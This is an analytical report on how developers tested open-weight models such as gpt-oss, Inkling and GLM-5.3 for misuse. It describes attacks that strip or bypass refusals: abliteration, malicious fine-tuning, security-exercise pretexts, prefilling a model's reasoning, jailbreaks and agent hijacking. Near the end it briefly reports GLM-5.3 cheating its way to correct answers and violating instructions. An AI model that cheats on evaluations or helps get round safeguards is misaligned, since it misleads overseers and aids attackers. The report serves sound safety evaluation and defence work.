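The argument about absolute risk is that fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High because it is generally weaker than o3, which is also below High. This works if the tests measure the right abilities and OpenAI's attack got close to the most that anyone could get out of the model. If the attack fell short, the distance between o3 and the threshold matters. Suppose High were 100 on an invented scale, with o3 at 95 and fine-tuned gpt-oss at 90. An attacker who could add another 12 points would reach High, even though OpenAI ranked the two models correctly.

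In biology, o3 seems to have been fairly close to the High threshold. METR notes that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations and fell short only on ProtocolQA. It also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with gpt-oss. The claims that o3 and gpt-oss were below High therefore depended heavily on o3's difficulty with lab procedures. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and the comparison with experts on TroubleshootingBench used 52.

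The evidence suggests a wider safety margin for hacking. OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High in this area, and none of the tested models could complete even the easier cyber ranges unaided. A somewhat better attack on gpt-oss would still have left it far below High.

Falling below the High threshold is also less reassuring for gpt-oss than for o3, because OpenAI could still withdraw o3. But OpenAI used the same threshold for both models, without the wider margin for open weights that Tse and colleagues later recommended.

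Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that often stop real attackers. OpenAI's threshold is about what a novice could do with a model's help, but the tests score the model's own answers. The scores might overstate that help, because a novice may not be able to tell which answers matter, or understate it, because a model that does badly on a hard exam may still help a beginner past a basic problem.

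Unlike OpenAI's tests, Meta's uplift studies of Llama 3 involved real users, but they used an unmodified model. OpenAI could have estimated the worst case more directly by having novices use its fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss, but that trial would have cost more and needed careful security.

### What OpenAI's attack left out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attack had limits. Their training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. For instance, the hacking data included plenty of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The model used a basic browser or terminal. Other researchers had improved results by letting a system keep notes on its progress and delegate parts of a task, and specialist software might also have helped.

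OpenAI had also filtered material on hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and didn't add it back for the attack, though an attacker might try to. Wallace and colleagues suspect that adding it back would bring no quick gain, since gpt-oss was about as good at biology as the similarly capable o4-mini, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this.

All of these omissions could make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it is. In the model card, OpenAI says its hacking results are probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them substantially. So although the study was meant to estimate the "worst case", it shows only the worst that OpenAI managed with the methods it tried. That is far more informative than a refusal rate, but others may eventually go well beyond it.

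The comparison with other open models is biased in the other direction. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with models it had not fine-tuned and mostly ran without browsing. The same training would probably have made them more dangerous too. As a partial check, OpenAI tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a web-research product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. Even with this disadvantage, the other models scored close to gpt-oss on most biology tests, so the claim that releasing gpt-oss added little risk is better supported than the claim about absolute risk. The main exception is TroubleshootingBench, where even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models.

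For hacking, OpenAI published a comparison of gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models, so its marginal-risk argument covers only biology. It may have thought a comparison with other open models was unnecessary because gpt-oss's absolute hacking ability was so low.

The release seems reasonable on the evidence available in August 2025, mainly because people who wanted help with biology could already download models of similar ability. The same results would be a much weaker justification for releasing a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps can add up over successive releases, and they expect future open models to need new protections, possibly including resistance to fine-tuning.

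### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI and hacking, to comment on its method before release. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, and talked with OpenAI's researchers for an hour. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

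METR published its own account in October 2025. It had submitted 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | It found that an earlier version overstated performance, fixed the test and reran all the models |
| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | It added the lab procedures with planted errors |
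| Show how results change with more computing at test time | It published this for biology and for hacking, though METR credits it for only one evaluation |
| Define the attacker's money, skill and data | It added the description of the assumed attacker |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | It reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for High | It explained why it used ProtocolQA but didn't publish the criteria |

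METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. It also cites OpenAI's figure of nine out of 17 recommendations adopted, although the numbers in METR's summary add up to eight.

The first two changes improved the study's use of ProtocolQA, which most needed improvement. This was the test that o3 had failed, so an error in it could have distorted OpenAI's view of the threshold. Fine-tuning on similar problems gave gpt-oss a fairer chance of passing.

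OpenAI rejected three urgent proposals. The first was to apply best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes several attempts and keeps the best, to all its evaluations. OpenAI had already tried similar methods on some of them and expected little gain on the rest. The second was to remove ProtocolQA from its criteria, because a reviewer argued that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA, which it thought gave a warning that the other tests didn't. The third was to estimate what someone could do by using a closed model wherever it would answer and an open model for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless proxy questions, so the exercise would reveal little.

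The missing criteria for High are the most serious gap. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but it didn't share them, the reasoning for them or how it had registered them. It said the decision was holistic and also considered threat models and available safeguards. Such a decision requires judgement, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied its rule consistently without knowing the rule. They have to trust OpenAI's placement of o3 below the threshold and any conclusion about gpt-oss that depends on it.

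METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions about bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. An earlier version of the instructions also invited ideas for mitigations, and METR offered one low-priority idea, which OpenAI didn't adopt.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison about the criteria for High between the draft and final versions of the paper. METR agreed and says that its conclusions didn't change.

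### Later open-weight models

OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models built on gpt-oss. It recommends them for checking content against a written policy, which makes them closer to companion classifiers than to a general-purpose successor. OpenAI used the original gpt-oss models as the baseline when it tested the new models' safety.

gpt-oss appears to remain OpenAI's newest general-purpose open-weight model. The releases that OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and the company doesn't describe any of them as open-weight.

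## What did other developers do for their open releases?

By early 2026, few developers had followed OpenAI's example. In a survey published that March, Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports on most leading open-weight models gave no results for tampered copies. Gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Other developers may have run such tests privately.

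Developers also reveal little about data filtering. Many block websites known for adult or toxic content, but they follow no common standard. Their model cards often leave out how much text they removed and how much computing power they used to remove it. Casper and colleagues say this makes it hard to compare developers' filtering.

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tested Inkling with its refusals removed before releasing it on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion at a time, and accepts text, images and audio. Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, followed on 30 July.

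Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company decided to publish the weights of two models. Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the decision depended mainly on marginal risk. Because Inkling handles images and sound, is easy to customise and is available to anyone, the company also considered whether it might make an existing danger easier to exploit.

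Thinking Machines' internal tests measured the models' knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The company also tested the models with direct requests for harmful content and with tasks that required tools. It paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. Both models performed about as well as other open-weight models.

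Four outside organisations had early access:

| Tester | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Whether people could get the model to break Thinking Machines' rules |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous ability in CBRN weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognises that it is being tested |

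Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no ability in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. In the tests that covered safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

Comparing a new model's safeguards with those of existing open-weight models sets a low bar. *Security Stress Test* reports FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request that FAR.AI made directly, but three kinds of hostile prompting succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. A new model could therefore have very fragile refusals and still be no worse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

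### Inkling without its refusals

Thinking Machines accepted that anyone with the weights could remove the models' refusals, so it didn't rely on them to justify the release. It fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its CBRN and hacking tests. The company says these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

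Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities and credits OpenAI with the framework. But the study it describes corresponds only to the first half of OpenAI's, removing the model's refusals. OpenAI then trained gpt-oss on biology problems and hacking exercises to make it more skilled, and Thinking Machines doesn't report any training of that kind. Its result is evidence of what Inkling already knew, and much weaker evidence of what an attacker with good training data could add.

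That omission matters because the company promotes its models as easy to customise and sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. Someone who downloads the weights can do the same training without the monitoring that is possible on Tinker.

OpenAI published scores for its altered model, rival models and the human baselines, but Thinking Machines published only its conclusion about the altered versions of Inkling. It doesn't say which open models it compared them with in those tests, or whether it had removed those models' refusals too. If it hadn't, Inkling would have looked more dangerous by comparison, which would strengthen the conclusion. The company also doesn't say whether FAR.AI worked with the altered versions.

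Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling can read images, so it might help someone interpret the results of a laboratory procedure. Thinking Machines says it considered this kind of risk, but it reports no results from a biology test that used images.

The conclusion is still plausible, because stronger open models were already available. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, scored 82.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% and GLM-5.2 40.1%. These tests don't measure weapons knowledge or hacking directly, but they make it unlikely that Inkling was far ahead of its rivals in either.

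Inkling-Small is a less clear-cut case than Inkling under Thinking Machines' own test of accessibility. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same safety process and reaches the same conclusion. The smaller model slightly outscored the larger one on Terminal Bench and on graduate-level science questions. In compressed form it needs at least 180 gigabytes of processor memory, compared with 600 for Inkling, so far more people can afford to run or alter it. However, it scored only 20.6% on a test of factual recall, against Inkling's 43.9%. That probably makes it less useful for biology, where many details are hard to work out by reasoning.

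Both models, like Muse Glimmer, carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Thinking Machines acknowledges in the model cards that the models sometimes comply with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play. It recommends that companies add a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard.

### How rival models handle harmful prompts

Thinking Machines also published refusal results for other developers' models on the StrongREJECT and FORTRESS tests. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests. FORTRESS has hostile prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, along with harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

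| Model | Developer | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, hostile | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 98.6 | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 98.7 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 98.5 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 99.8 | 65.6 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 98.6 | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Google | 98.0 | 65.2 | 98.0 |
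| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | OpenAI | 98.5 | 82.4 | 98.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | Anthropic | 98.7 | 96.0 | 55.1 |

The StrongREJECT scores are within two points of each other, so all these developers have evidently taught their models to refuse straightforward harmful requests. The models' scores on hostile prompts differ much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score agrees with FAR.AI's findings, which gives some reason to trust a comparison published by a competitor. Closed models don't always do better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below four of the five open ones. Claude Fable 5 resisted hostile prompts best, but its score on harmless prompts suggests that it refused many legitimate requests.

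These scores apply only to the models as released. An attacker who abliterates Nemotron gains little by choosing DeepSeek instead, even though DeepSeek is much easier to fool with prompts.

The table below covers the wider set of safeguards. "Not reported" means that the developer's published account doesn't mention the safeguard. "Not checked" means that the developer may or may not have used or reported it.

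| Safeguard | Inkling | GLM-5.3 | Latest open models from Google, NVIDIA, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous subjects out of training data | Some filtering for safety; subjects not reported | Not checked | Not checked |
| Refusal training | Yes, judging by its refusals | Yes | Outside tests found refusals in Gemma, Nemotron, DeepSeek and Kimi models; Mistral not checked |
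| Companion classifier | None supplied, as far as reported; users advised to add one | Systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work | Not checked |
| Licence limits on use | None (Apache 2.0) | None for the smaller Flash version (MIT licence); full model not checked | Google's policy for Gemma forbade getting around safety filters; others not checked |
| Developer's own test of a tampered copy | Yes, with refusals removed | Not checked | Not checked |
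| Training for tamper resistance | Not reported | Not checked | Not checked |

Some developers let people use a model before publishing its weights, which lets outsiders test it first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government testing institutes, appeared before the weights were released. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary look at hacking ability, but short for a fine-tuning study like OpenAI's.

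### GLM-5.2 and the requests it didn't refuse

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risk, judged that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

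Despite that result, GLM-5.2 did refuse some harmful requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave it 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusals. The jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

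CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The tasks included no stated criminal purpose, and the model never refused, over as many as 300 turns. The way SaferAI framed its tasks probably explains much of the difference between its result and CAISI's first one. A security researcher checking whether a flaw is serious and a criminal planning to use it may ask for the same work, so a model that refuses based on stated bad intentions won't stop a criminal who leaves them out.

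It also means that removing GLM-5.2's refusals would add little to its usefulness for this kind of hacking. OpenAI had found the same with gpt-oss, which also never refused OpenAI's practice hacking exercises. Refusals mattered more in biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

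CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters the developer runs on its servers, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines from the downloaded weights. This fairly compares what users face, but part of the difference comes from the filters rather than better refusal training. CAISI didn't test a copy of any model with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

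Z.ai did better at protecting its users from agent hijacking. None of 31 publicly available attacks, which hide instructions in material such as emails and documents, succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also held out longer against attacks that adapted to it than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. Like Meta's firewall for agents, this protection benefits the person running the model, who therefore has no reason to remove it.

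CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though well behind the best closed models. It earned 21.4% of the available credit across all 41 ExploitBench flaws, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model often managed the early stages of a simulated attack but didn't complete any of the long attack scenarios.

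According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards.

### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, more cautiously. It had trained the model in controlled environments specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

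Z.ai published these scores but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for this kind of work. Z.ai also released a 320-billion-parameter Flash version, which people had already been using under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it.

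Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights, and a researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first case they knew of in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for holding back open weights. Concordia wrote its risk framework for open-weight models jointly with Z.ai, so it isn't a disinterested judge, but the delay does appear to have been new.

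Z.ai couldn't easily use the marginal-risk argument that Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied on, because when it published GLM-5.3's weights, people who wanted that level of help with hacking couldn't download an equally good alternative. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note in Anthropic's report twelve days later.

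### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced about five months earlier. The table combines results from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* and Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic attempted control-flow hijacks, which take over what a program does next, in 100 tasks.

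| Model | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Full control-flow hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56 of 410 attempts | 6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 attempts | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 0% |

Chance could easily explain the differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on both tests. The numbers in the last column are so small that even four successes against none is weak evidence by itself. The ExploitBench result is more convincing because it is based on 410 attempts and is consistent with CAISI's separate judgement.

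Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. Kumari reports that the researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. The sessions used isolated test systems. Because experts guided the model, the sessions don't show how far a novice would have got.

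The Flash version produced an attack on Chrome by combining two flaws that were already public. A person spent 20 minutes on it and the model worked for eight hours, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Attackers often exploit flaws after a fix is announced but before people install it, so cheap help with known flaws could be dangerous even if the model never found a new one.

### Refusals before and after tampering

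The unmodified GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, Tom's Hardware reports, without giving a percentage. For a rough idea of the starting point, GLM-5.2 scored 98.5% on StrongREJECT in Thinking Machines' comparison. Anthropic then abliterated GLM-5.3:

| Test | GLM-5.3's refusal rate after abliteration |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | About 3% |
| HarmBench | 2% |
| StrongREJECT | 12% |

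ITmedia reports these three figures, which average about 6%, the same overall rate that Tom's Hardware reports. The Flash version still refused 14% of the time.

Anthropic also measured how often the model took part in harmful work in a simulated setting. A prompt that presented the work as a security exercise succeeded 64% of the time. Writing the opening of the model's private reasoning, so that the model appeared to have already decided to go ahead, succeeded 92% of the time. The abliterated copy took part 100% of the time. ITmedia cautions that these figures come from different conditions, so the 100% doesn't mean that every attack on GLM-5.3 works.

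Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Only the 64% is much evidence of the quality of Z.ai's own work, because a better-trained model might have recognized the false pretext more often. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the start of its reasoning or edit its weights, and Z.ai had no proven way to prevent either. None of these attacks succeeded against Claude with its safeguards in place, but outsiders don't have Claude's weights, so that comparison mostly reflects the difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one.

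The stronger criticism is of Z.ai's decision to release the model, because Z.ai had deliberately trained it to be good at finding vulnerabilities and published it in a form where its refusals would not last. Under the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. Anthropic's abliterated copy is a modest version of that test, since abliteration removed refusals but added no skill. The copy kept nearly all of the original's ability.

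### What an attacker would have to pay

It is unclear which version cost Anthropic $4,400 to abliterate. ITmedia gives the figure for GLM-5.3 in general, but Tom's Hardware attributes it to Flash. If Tom's Hardware is right, abliterating the larger model would probably cost more.

Tom's Hardware argues that running the model is the real obstacle. It estimates that renting eight suitable processors costs about $30 an hour, so generating 100 million tokens at 100 a second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes the processors produce a single stream of text, but operators usually run many at once, which makes each token far cheaper. At the same hourly rate, the eight hours of model work behind the Chrome attack would cost about $240. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts, and there might be several. The total cost could deter a teenager but would hardly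 deter an established criminal group.

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it was calling for limits on the pace of AI development when it published the report. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was also considering a stock-market listing, and speculates that closed developers are losing customers to cheaper open models. Anthropic chose the tests, and one of the hacking benchmarks is its own. It did acknowledge that GLM-5.3 could help defenders as well as attackers.

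CAISI's assessment supports the claim about hacking ability, though CAISI is an American government body assessing a Chinese product. Irregular provided a further check in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks, which GLM-5.2 had failed at in Irregular's earlier tests. In separate evaluations, GLM-5.3 violated its instructions. A model that cheats can score higher than its skill warrants, so testers need to check how GLM-5.3 reached its answers before accepting a high score.

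## Does removing dangerous material from training data work, and who has relied on it?

Abliterating GLM-5.3 was worthwhile because removing its refusals left nearly all of its hacking skill intact. Developers filter pretraining data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. In small research models, filtering has withstood far more fine-tuning than defences added after pretraining. OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, apparently less thoroughly, and saw almost no difference in the model's biology scores.

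### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text related to biological threats removed. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They used the subject matter of WMDP's biology questions as a harmless stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI's account of the paper describes this subject matter as prerequisite knowledge for causing biological harm.

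The full filter works in stages, so that the expensive check applies to only a small part of the data.

1. Llama 3.3 70B reads 24,453 documents on the target subject and lists their key terms.
2. A text search looks for those terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training set. This clears more than 90% of the data very cheaply.
3. A small classifier reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it belongs to the target subject. The developer removes documents above a chosen threshold. The researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 examples, including ordinary biology papers, so that it would learn the difference.

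Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

O'Brien and Casper's team tried two versions. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more high-quality and specialist material.

| Version | Documents removed from the web text | Documents removed from the final 50 billion tokens |
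|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42%, by keywords alone | 9.36%, by keywords alone |
| Weak filter | 8.42%, by keywords alone | 4.96%, by keywords and then the classifier |

Both versions therefore dropped every web document with two flagged terms, although the classifier would have cleared some of them. The researchers preferred removing too much to missing something. The classifier was also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. Filtering this way therefore removes a lot of harmless biology text.

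The models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained as chat assistants. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The standard Llama 3 8B scores about 70%, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a good commercial model of similar size.

Filtering worked well on the models as released. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that prevents choosing by elimination by not showing the four possible answers side by side. They did better than chance on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but much worse than the unfiltered model. The team found no overall loss in general knowledge, reading or common-sense reasoning.

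### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For comparison, the *Deep Ignorance* team added circuit breakers to the unfiltered model. Based on Che and colleagues' tests, they considered circuit breakers the best existing defence against tampering. In one variant, they also trained the model against attacks on its internal activations. They left out TAR because it was expensive and hard to run reliably, and because they read outside tests as showing that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. That was a sensible use of a limited budget, but it leaves open how filtering compares with TAR.

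The attackers fine-tuned each model on two passes through the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, which took about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Some runs changed all the weights and others used parameter-efficient fine-tuning. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models' scores can improve with this fine-tuning but stay well below the unfiltered model's. According to the team, filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as long as the defences added after training.

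Filtering also held up against training on harmless text, which had revived much of what RepNoise suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if those models had never learned the material.

The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still cheap to run. They hope the difficulty of finding good training data will be a greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably exaggerates the obstacle, since it covers test questions as well as documents, in three subjects, and the biology documents are scientific papers. But detailed material about real weapons would be harder to find, and an attacker would need the expertise to recognise it.

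### When the model can look things up

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of scientific papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did poorly from memory and well when the abstract was in the prompt.

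Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model fixed this, because they disrupt the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But every model failed when the testers fine-tuned it and then supplied the passage, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can do both.

This weakness is more serious than when most people used models just to answer questions. Gpt-oss, for instance, can browse the web. A user can also connect a downloaded model to a private library of papers, where no search engine will screen the queries.

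However, each abstract in the test contained the answer, which makes it about the easiest kind of lookup. The test doesn't show that a model with no background in virology could find the right papers, notice that two of them conflict and work out why an experiment has failed. Biosecurity specialists worry about those skills, which filtering might still impair. Multiple-choice questions can't settle whether it does, and these models were too weak for a realistic trial.

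### What OpenAI did for gpt-oss

OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful text, especially on hazardous biology, from gpt-oss's pretraining data. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but whose biology data hadn't been reduced this way. They used the same training to remove both models' refusals, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison.

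The model gpt-oss did no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. It should have done worse if reducing the dangerous material in its training data had worked. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains.

O'Brien admits that his team's positive results are hard to reconcile with this. But *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything on its chosen subject, while OpenAI's reduced datasets kept half of the relevant text. Models usually gain less from each additional text on a subject, so removing half of a large collection may have little effect.

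Suppose each doubling of the biology text adds three points to a model's score. (The number is invented, and real learning is less regular.) Halving the text would then lower the score by three points, which would be easy to miss when comparing two models that differ in many other ways. Removing 99% of it would lower the score by about 20 points, which would be obvious.

The models and the tests also differed. Gpt-oss is about 17 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models and was trained extensively in reasoning, so it may be able to work out some of what it never read. OpenAI's tests include finding errors in laboratory procedures, which takes general scientific skill as well as knowledge of particular facts. The WMDP questions depend more on facts, which are what a filter removes most directly.

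### Would adding the data back help an attacker?

Wallace and colleagues cautiously infer from the same comparison that if a model with half the biology data does as well as one with all of it, attackers may not get "quick wins" by giving gpt-oss more biology text. This is plausible for ordinary biology papers, the kind of data OpenAI cut by half, but much less convincing for the hazardous text that the GPT-4o filters removed.

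The paper says that o4-mini's data was not halved in the same way, but it doesn't say whether that data went through the same hazard filters. If it did, both models lacked the hazardous text, and comparing them can't show what that text would add. An attacker would presumably look for this kind of material rather than another general collection of biology papers.

If OpenAI is right anyway, the reason would be that gpt-oss already has most of the knowledge in the extra data. That would mean the filter worked poorly, even if it also left an attacker little to add. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning brought only limited gains to a model that had very little of the relevant knowledge. An attacker would gain little quickly in either case, but one who started with gpt-oss would end up with a far more knowledgeable model.

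OpenAI could have tested the inference directly, because it had the removed text, the unreleased model and a set of biology tests. Continuing gpt-oss's pretraining on the removed text and rerunning the tests would have shown how much knowledge the filters had withheld and how many tokens an attacker would need to restore it.

### Anthropic's filtering experiments

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) in August 2025, within days of *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave both models in a pair the same number of training documents.

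Anthropic reported that filtering cut harmful knowledge by 33% with no significant loss of useful ability. The 33% refers to the model's lead over random guessing, which scores 25% on WMDP questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the lead shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that this was a weak test of how much a filter can remove. A stricter filter could have removed more, but Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

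The experiment is more informative about how to choose a filter. The team tried six ways of spotting harmful documents, from searching for a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each one. Claude did best in a preliminary test but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team scanned everything with a much smaller model and then tried using Claude to double-check the documents that model flagged.

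This combination should have been more precise than the small model alone, but a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The preliminary test used documents that Claude wrote, and Chen and colleagues suspect they were too unlike real web pages. A developer therefore can't tell from a classifier's accuracy alone whether filtering will work, and has to train a model to find out.

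The models in this study were for research. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining the filtered models on harmful data, leaving that for future work.

### Who reports filtering dangerous subjects

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer reporting that it filtered dangerous science out of an open-weight model's training data. Meta's website filters for Llama 3 left most of the hazardous biology in place, and Thinking Machines didn't name the subjects it filtered. Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers adopting data filtering, but the term covers anything from blocking a list of adult websites to using a classifier to detect weapons research.

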